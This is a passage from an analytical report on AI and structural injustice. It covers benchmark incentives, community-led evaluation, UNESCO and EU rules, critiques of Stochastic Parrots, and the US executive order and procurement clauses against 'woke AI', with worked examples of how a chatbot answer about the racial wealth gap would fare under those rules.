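Their argument that the injustice is avoidable has two main premises: that the harms are now foreseeable, and that the large laboratories have the power to change the system. An invented example supports the first premise. In it, a benchmark has 1,000 questions, 50 of them about Africa and South Asia. With the same budget, a laboratory could raise its accuracy on those 50 from 60 to 80 per cent, or on the other 950 from 80 to 82 per cent. The first option gains 10 correct answers and the second 19, so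 a laboratory that wants a higher ranking will choose the second. If half the questions were about Africa and South Asia, the first option would gain 100 correct answers and the second 10.

Whoever writes the benchmark can therefore change the incentive cheaply, so this part of the injustice looks avoidable. A rich laboratory could pay for better questions and publish separate scores for each region. It is less clear that any laboratory could end the industry's dependence on rankings, since one that stopped reporting popular scores might lose customers to a rival that kept reporting them. Branford and Kraft accept that change will require collective action and that the field still lacks a better alternative, so this dependence is avoidable only if the powerful cooperate.

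The harms on their list also differ greatly in severity. Unlike Sandy, a researcher whose work gets little attention is not threatened with deprivation. The harm is more serious for people whose languages and circumstances the resulting systems handle badly.

### An evaluation designed with prison abolitionists

Branford and Kraft want communities to run more evaluations themselves. Wang, Epps and colleagues (2025), in *AI for Abolition?*, had begun a project of this kind with practitioners of restorative and transformative justice, two alternatives to punishment. Restorative justice brings together people who caused harm and people who suffered it to repair the harm. Transformative justice also considers the social conditions that led to it. Many practitioners belong to the movement to abolish prisons.

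The researchers interviewed nine practitioners across the United States with nearly 100 years of combined experience. Six then joined a "dreaming session", where they checked the researchers' conclusions, heard a short introduction to AI, and imagined in small groups how technology might help them mediate a conflict. They mostly wanted help with ordinary work, such as preparing agendas, drafting emails and producing the statistics that funders ask for. None of the uses they settled on had AI deal directly with the people in a dispute.

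The researchers used these discussions to derive 12 questions for judging a model's answers. Some address structural injustice, including whether an answer recognises unequal power and explains the shortcomings of existing institutions. Another is whether it assumes that everyone involved can take personal responsibility, which the practitioners also wanted and evidently thought compatible with recognising structural injustice.

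The researchers had not yet tested any models when the paper appeared, and were still collecting examples of practitioners' work to base the prompts on. They planned to give each prompt ten times to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a system called Change Agent, and to have annotators choose between pairs of answers and rate them against the 12 values.

The questions suit a tool that practitioners choose, but they would make a poor standard for a general chatbot. They reward answers that avoid words such as "punishment" and "should" and look for alternatives where courts or university offices would cause more harm, but someone who wants to report an assault to the police needs plain instructions. The planned annotators would also specialise in social justice, so they might well share the same politics.

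### UNESCO and the European Union

International rules concentrate on discrimination by AI systems. In November 2021, UNESCO's member states adopted a non-binding Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. It calls on those who build and use AI to promote social justice and avoid reinforcing discriminatory or biased outcomes, and it asks governments to keep gender stereotypes out of AI systems. The passage on stereotypes comes closest to the subject of this report, because a stereotype describes a group. In a 2024 study of older models, UNESCO reported that one of them described women in domestic roles four times as often as men. But a model could stop doing that and still not explain why women earn less.

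The EU's AI Act is binding, and most of its detailed requirements apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Developers of these systems must examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and must meet standards of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Branford and Kraft fear that these standards will give flawed benchmarks official authority. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, and the Act's preamble mentions harmful bias and discrimination in connection with those risks.

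These provisions would cover a hiring system that marked down single mothers, but none sets a standard for how a chatbot should explain why single mothers are often poor. A regulator might count an answer that blamed their character as harmful bias, but could hardly do the same with a vague answer. Lawmakers have good reason for restraint, since a law that prescribed explanations of poverty would need an official account of its causes.

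### Objections and replies

In *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots*, the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (2021) endorsed most of *Stochastic Parrots* but thought it was wrong to target model size. A small model trained on bad text is just as much a parrot, he argued, so warnings about size might lead people to trust small models too much. Gebru answered that the paper's idea of size included the amount of training data. One reader added that size makes a model harder to inspect. Goldberg's point is still a good one, because the paper shows that a large dataset is not necessarily diverse but does not show that a smaller one would be more diverse.

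Goldberg also objected that the paper presents one political view, "very much north-american and left-leaning", without acknowledging the alternatives. He considers it legitimate to build either a model that reflects language as people use it or one that reflects the world as the developer thinks it should be. A program that has never seen a slur cannot detect one, and historians may want a model that preserves the prejudices of the texts they study.

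Readers replied beneath his post that the paper describes risks and doesn't prescribe a cure, and that nobody demands a similar disclaimer from researchers who assume bigger models are better. A stronger reply is that web text is not a neutral record of how people use language, so leaving it alone is also a choice. Bender and colleagues admit that turning a disputed idea such as sexual harassment into an algorithm is "necessarily political", but that doesn't settle whose politics should prevail. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026), which supports making AI more just, warns that a single algorithm of universal justice would be dangerous and that a system should not hide its moral premises. The abolition project is more open about its premises than most, because it publishes its principles.

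The claim about "hegemonic" views can also be too broad to test. Critics can say that chatbots have absorbed the dominant outlook when they repeat racial stereotypes, and the outlook of educated professionals when the same chatbots give left-leaning answers about taxes and the death penalty. If the claim fits any answer a chatbot might give, those answers are not evidence for it. The critics' best defence is that the individual steps in their argument are testable. Anyone can count the languages in a dataset, and Stranisci and colleagues checked which groups' sentences web filters remove. Predictions about finished chatbots need separate evidence because alignment training changes what a model writes, as OpenAI's name study found.

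Some people who worry about a future AI disaster consider this debate a distraction. In March 2023 thousands of people, including Elon Musk, signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems. Its first reference was to *Stochastic Parrots*, whose authors rejected the letter and argued that it drew attention away from harms already occurring.

Gebru, who now runs the Distributed AI Research Institute, has not softened her criticism. In *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, an interview published on November 5 (Duran, 2026), she said that "magical machine gods don't exist" and that the billionaires who warn of extinction are really asking the public to let them control the technology. She recalled asking Musk in 2015 whether climate change was the real existential risk, and said he replied that it would not kill every human being but AI could. Her book *Deep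 Unlearning*, part memoir and part manifesto, is due in February 2027.

Her suspicion about motives is a reason to examine the warnings closely, but a self-serving warning can still be correct. Likewise, Google's commercial interest in language models does not refute its complaints about her paper. The two kinds of concern also don't always compete. The documentation that Bender and Gebru asked for would help both an official checking whether a model has learned how to make a weapon and a researcher checking whose accounts of eviction it was trained on.

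## The US purchasing rules against "woke AI"

Unlike the European Union's AI Act, US government policy sets a standard for how a chatbot should describe society, though only for the models the government buys. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025), lists concepts it treats as ideology, of which "systemic racism" is the closest to structural injustice.

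### The government's reasons

The White House argued that Americans will rely on AI to learn and to find information, and that models become less accurate when developers build ideologies or social agendas into them. It called diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) one of the most "pervasive and destructive" of these ideologies. Employers and universities mostly use the term for programmes that recruit and support people from under-represented groups. The order gives it a wider meaning where AI is concerned:

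- the "suppression or distortion of factual information about race or sex"
- manipulating how people of different races or sexes appear in a model's outputs
- incorporating concepts like "critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism"
- discriminating by race or sex

The order gives three examples without naming the models. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers, an apparent reference to the Gemini images. Another refused to make pictures celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races. A third responded that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The White House added that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market but has a duty not to buy ones that sacrifice accuracy to ideology.

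The first two examples are good reasons for concern, since one model got history wrong and the other treated people unequally. But none of the three examples shows a model explaining why one group is worse off than another, so they don't support putting "systemic racism" on the list. Historians have also documented laws and institutions that held a racial group back, as in American housing.

A defender of the list could answer that people also use the phrase for a stronger theory, that any gap between racial groups is itself proof of racism. The defender could add that a model should not present this theory as settled fact to an official who asks why exam results differ between two school districts, particularly when many of the taxpayers who paid for the model reject the theory. That objection to the theory is fair, but the order lists the concept without separating the theory from the documented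 cases.

### What the order requires

The first principle requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, science and objectivity, and admit uncertainty where reliable evidence is incomplete or conflicting. The second requires them to be neutral and nonpartisan and not to "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI." Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs.

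That ban does not apply if the user's prompt calls for the judgement, or if the judgement is "readily accessible" to the user. The second exception is clearer in light of a later section, which lets vendors comply by disclosing their ideological judgements in documents such as the system prompt or the model's specifications. If a developer's published rules stated that its model would call racial segregation unjust, the developer could reasonably argue that it had not hidden that judgement.

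The order's definitions section does not define DEI. An official who wants to know what "such as DEI" covers will probably turn to the opening section, so the list of concepts there could affect a contract even though it imposes no duty of its own.

Agencies must write the principles into their contracts. If a vendor doesn't fix a violation within a reasonable period, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor the cost of removing the model. The order gives private citizens no right to sue, even if they get a slanted answer from a government chatbot.

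### The budget office's memo

Trump gave the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agencies' spending and management, 120 days to issue guidance. Its director, Russell Vought, signed memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), on December 11, three weeks late. The memo applies the principles to any language model an agency buys, whatever its use. Vought exempted national security systems but encouraged agencies to follow the principles there too. He also exempted AI that contractors use incidentally in their own administration. For free open-source models, agencies should check how well they fit the principles but need not apply the full requirements.

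Vought's memo repeats the order's neutrality principle almost word for word, including both exceptions, but drops "such as DEI" after "ideological dogmas". It also omits the order's list of concepts, so it never mentions "systemic racism". Read alone, the memo is even-handed, because a model that volunteered free-market dogma would violate the principle as much as one that volunteered critical race theory. But a memo can't amend an executive order, and Vought wrote this one to carry the order out, so a cautious vendor would still take the order's list into account.

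Agencies must ask every vendor for four things:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarises the training, the known risks and the test scores
- resources for users, such as tutorials or developer guides
- a way for users to give feedback on outputs that violate the principles

These are modest demands. Developers usually write the first three documents anyway, and a general email inbox is enough for the fourth.

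Agencies may ask for more if they need it, especially for chatbots the public will use. They can request the methods and results of bias tests, for which Vought suggested using pairs of prompts on political topics, as Anthropic did. They can also ask what the content filters block, what the vendor changed to satisfy a foreign government, and what an intermediary added to someone else's model. The request most relevant to inequality concerns the system prompt, particularly any instructions for handling evidence that is incomplete, contradictory or open to interpretation. Vought told agencies to avoid demanding model weights where practicable.

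Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies and to give their staff a way to report outputs that break the principles. A federal employee who thinks an answer about housing discrimination is ideological can therefore complain to both the agency and the vendor. The memo contains no test for whether such a complaint is justified.

Vought also told agencies to make the relevant requirements "material" to eligibility and payment, meaning that a breach is serious enough to affect whether the vendor gets paid. An agency can terminate the contract for default if the vendor refuses to correct a breach. A vendor that knowingly conceals a breach of a material term may also face a suit under the False Claims Act, which allows triple damages, so a dispute over the vague term "ideological" could be expensive. The order has no expiry date, but the memo expires after two years,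 in December 2027, unless the director of the budget office decides otherwise.

### From the memo to contract clauses

The Department of Energy wrote its own clause. Its *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a May 8 letter to contracting officers, tells them to use the clause wherever AI is a main part of a purchase. The clause does not yet cover the large contracts under which outside organisations run the department's laboratories. It requires a model not to favour or disfavour any party, ideology or viewpoint "in its default behavior", meaning when the user has not explicitly asked for a particular perspective. Vendors must test for demographic as well as ideological bias, so the department evidently did not take a ban on DEI to mean that it should stop checking how models treat different groups.

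The General Services Administration (GSA) matters more because it arranges contracts that other agencies use. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), appeared in March. The draft restored the example that Vought had dropped, spelled out as "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion", and left out both of the order's exceptions. It made no allowance for a judgement that the user had requested, such as when an official preparing for a debate asks for the best argument for reparations.

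Another part of the March draft barred AI systems from refusing to produce an output because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". Anthropic lets Claude politely decline to give its opinion on divisive questions. If an official had asked Claude whether the racial wealth gap is unjust, Claude might have broken this provision by declining to answer, or a different one by answering frankly.

GSA published a second draft on June 17, and its *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) invited comments until August 3. The law firm Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) points out that the reference to DEI was gone again. But the ban on ideological judgements was more detailed, covering those that a contractor introduces through its choice of training data, fine-tuning, reference documents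 or system prompts.

The table shows how the wording on neutrality changed.

| Text | Wording on neutrality | Names DEI? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | No manipulating responses for "ideological dogmas" | Yes |
| Budget office memo, December 2025 | The same | No |
| GSA draft, March 2026 | The same, without the exceptions | Yes |
| Energy Department clause, May 2026 | No favouring any "political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default | No |
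| GSA draft, June 2026 | No "ideological dogmas", with a list of banned methods | No |
| GSA clause, October 2026 | No ban, but tests for "unsolicited ideological content" | No |

### Objections to the drafts

Lawyers objected that the drafts did not make clear what they prohibited. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* argues that the line between ideological content and a legitimate safety measure is subjective, and that the March draft gave no standard for drawing it. Some states increasingly require companies that use AI to test it for bias against demographic groups. The firm warns that officials could treat those tests as forbidden ideology. A federal agency could then penalise a company for testing that state law requires.

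The March draft also let the government run its own tests for "unsolicited ideological content" at any time and keep the methods secret. Secrecy makes sense because developers who know the questions can train a model to pass them. But a vendor that fails a secret test of an undefined quality has little chance of working out what to fix or showing that the test was wrong.

Contractors complained that GSA was holding the wrong people responsible. The order's ban applies to developers, who train the models. GSA's March draft applied it to "the Contractor", often a reseller or a software firm that has built a product on someone else's model. It also made the contractor answerable for the developer's compliance. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement objected to the June draft on the same ground in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). The Coalition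 wrote that most contractors only use or integrate a model and "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". It asked GSA to protect contractors from liability when a developer refuses to cooperate.

Palantir, which sells platforms that run other companies' models, called it "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for everything a third party's model does. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reports that Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule. Nvidia objected that the rule would in effect exclude models that anyone can download, because their publishers may have no dealings with the government and could not agree to its terms.

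These companies have a commercial interest in weaker rules, but their point about control is sound. Vought had recognised it in December, when he told agencies that the information available would depend on how close a vendor was to the developer. But GSA can make demands only of the firm that signs the contract. If that firm were not responsible for the model in its product, a developer could avoid the principles by selling through a reseller.

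The rules may also raise a free-speech question, because developers often sell the government the same model they offer the public. American courts give the government considerable freedom to choose what speech it pays for. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld rules that stopped family-planning projects from using federal funds to counsel patients about abortion. But in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), it struck down a requirement that groups receiving money to fight AIDS adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the requirement reached beyond the programme the government was funding. A rule about an agency's own copy of a model looks more like *Rust*, but the 2013 case would be a closer match if a developer had to retrain the model it sells to everybody. Developers can probably avoid retraining by giving the agency's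 copy its own system prompt.

### The clause that took effect in October

GSA changed the clause considerably in response. It announced the final version on September 28, 2026, and the clause took effect on October 19, according to Covington's *Inside Government Contracts*. The clause is a "class deviation", a departure from GSA's usual regulations that officials can use before the agency completes a formal rule. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the clause covers purchases of chatbots, agents and other products in which a language model is a material feature. It doesn't apply when a contractor uses a model only on its internal systems.

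The final text no longer bans embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". Instead, the contractor must use "reasonable efforts" to make the model "prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and acknowledge uncertainty (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The phrase "historical accuracy" in the drafts is now just "accuracy", which presumably includes history.

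The government kept the right to test models for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government". It can now suspend a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor had dealt with the problem. If an agency ends an order because of the vendor's failings, the clause caps the vendor's share of the removal costs at 25 per cent of the order's value, or $500,000 on a $2 million order.

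Jessica Tillipman, who directs government procurement law studies at George Washington University, greeted the removal of most references to "unbiased AI principles" with "Hallelujah". She said the changes show how unworkable the requirement was, technically and contractually (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). But the executive order still binds the agencies, and contractors must still document how they test for compliance with the principles if the government asks. The clause no longer lists the principles, so contractors have to look them up in the order, which mentions DEI, or in the memo, which does not.

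Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that the government should test models for bias. She worries that "ideological content" means different things to different people, and that an official could use the phrase to reject a vendor over content the government dislikes. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another rights group, thinks an official could still try to coerce a vendor, but sees less opportunity for "political weaponization" than in the drafts. GSA replied that it had used the comments to clarify definitions and contractors' obligations and to make the clause more commercially workable. It did not resolve McSherry's objection, because it did not define "ideological content".

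The Pentagon, by contrast, kept the principles explicit. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that John Tenaglia, who directs the department's contracting policy, sent acquisition leaders a memo on October 20 telling them that compliance with the order and Vought's memo is mandatory. He attached three templates. One helps the office that needs a model choose which disclosures to request, one tells bidders what to submit, and one supplies contract terms. Each part of the department can adapt the wording to the purchase and its risks. The guidance suggests that contracts define their key terms, which would address some of the complaints about vagueness, but the Army and the Navy could end up with different definitions.

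### Three answers under the rules

Suppose an analyst at a federal agency asks a chatbot why Black Americans hold less wealth than white Americans, and the reply contains three sentences:

> In 2022, the median white family had about six times as much wealth as the median Black family. One reason is that federal agencies refused for decades to insure mortgages in many Black neighbourhoods. This gap is unjust.

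Every version of the rules permits the first sentence, which states the disparity, because it is factual and easy to check. Leaving it out would be harder to defend, because the order treats suppressing factual information about race as a form of DEI. A model that refused to report racial gaps would therefore fit the White House's description of the problem. A vendor might still get into trouble if its model brought up racial gaps in answer to unrelated questions, since the Energy Department prohibits intentional "partisan framing" of ordinary requests for information.

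The second sentence attributes the gap partly to past policy. Federal mortgage insurance records support that claim, and the order requires historical accuracy, so the order, sensibly read, allows it. The doubt comes from the order's list of concepts. If the model had written "One reason is systemic racism in federal housing policy", it would have made nearly the same causal claim in words that the White House associates with DEI. The order can't sensibly ban every use of the phrase, because an official may need to know what critical race theory or systemic racism means. But a complaint about the "systemic racism" wording would be easier to write, and a test that searched for listed terms would flag that wording and pass the original.

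A claim about present-day discrimination is riskier. Under the truth-seeking principle, a model should report both the evidence that some employers still discriminate and the disagreement about how much of the gap this explains. A model that mentioned only discrimination could be criticized for bias, and leaving discrimination out would be just as selective, though fewer people might notice.

That difference could affect how developers respond. A vendor that fears an undefined test may decide it is safer for its model to cite "a range of historical factors" than to mention federal agencies and mortgages. The vaguer answer is worse by the order's own truth-seeking standard, but nobody is likely to report it. GSA's final clause reduces this incentive by requiring only reasonable efforts and dropping the ban, although the tests for ideological content remain.

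"This gap is unjust" is the sentence the rules most plausibly cover. The analyst asked for causes, not a moral judgement, so the first exception does not apply. But the order only forbids developers from encoding such judgements *intentionally*, and a model may have learned this one from its training text without the developer intending it. If the developer did intend it and had disclosed that, the second exception might apply. If the developer ignored repeated complaints, an agency would have better grounds for calling the judgement intentional, and Vought's memo supports terminating the contract when a vendor refuses to take corrective action.

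The Energy Department's clause is stricter because it also covers viewpoints that a model favours systematically by default, whatever the developer intended. A sentence would count as systematic if it appeared in most answers about wealth, but not if it appeared only once. GSA's October clause does not prohibit the sentence, but "unsolicited ideological content" describes it well, and GSA can suspend a model at any time. In practice, these provisions require little of OpenAI or Anthropic beyond what the companies' own rules on contested questions already require.

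The rules are much less clear about moral claims that hardly anyone disputes. A chatbot that volunteers "Slavery was a grave injustice" has made a moral judgement the analyst did not request. Few officials would call it ideological, but none of these texts separates contested judgements from settled ones. It is also unclear how evenly officials would apply the rules. The statement "This gap is fair, because it reflects what people have earned" is as much an unrequested judgement as its opposite, and the memo and the Energy Department's clause would treat the two alike. The operative part of the order would too, except that its only example of a dogma is one that conservatives oppose.

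### Whether models have changed

It is not yet clear whether any developer has changed a model because of these rules. Public statements about neutrality are weak evidence of such a change, because OpenAI's rule on objectivity and Anthropic's first slant tests came months before the order. In the Washington Post's test, six months after Vought's memo, GPT-5.5 still leaned heavily to the left. This is evidence against a large effect on the models the public uses, but a smaller effect can't be ruled out without a comparable earlier score.

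Public tests could also miss the change if a vendor gives an agency's copy of a model its own system prompt, because only people with access to that copy would see the different answers. Auditors could put the analyst's question to the government's copy and the public one many times each, and count how often each mentions the mortgage policy and how often it volunteers a verdict. If the government's copy left out the verdict but still mentioned the mortgage policy, the rules would be working as the order's two principles intend. If it left out both, the vendor would have sacrificed truth-seeking for neutrality.
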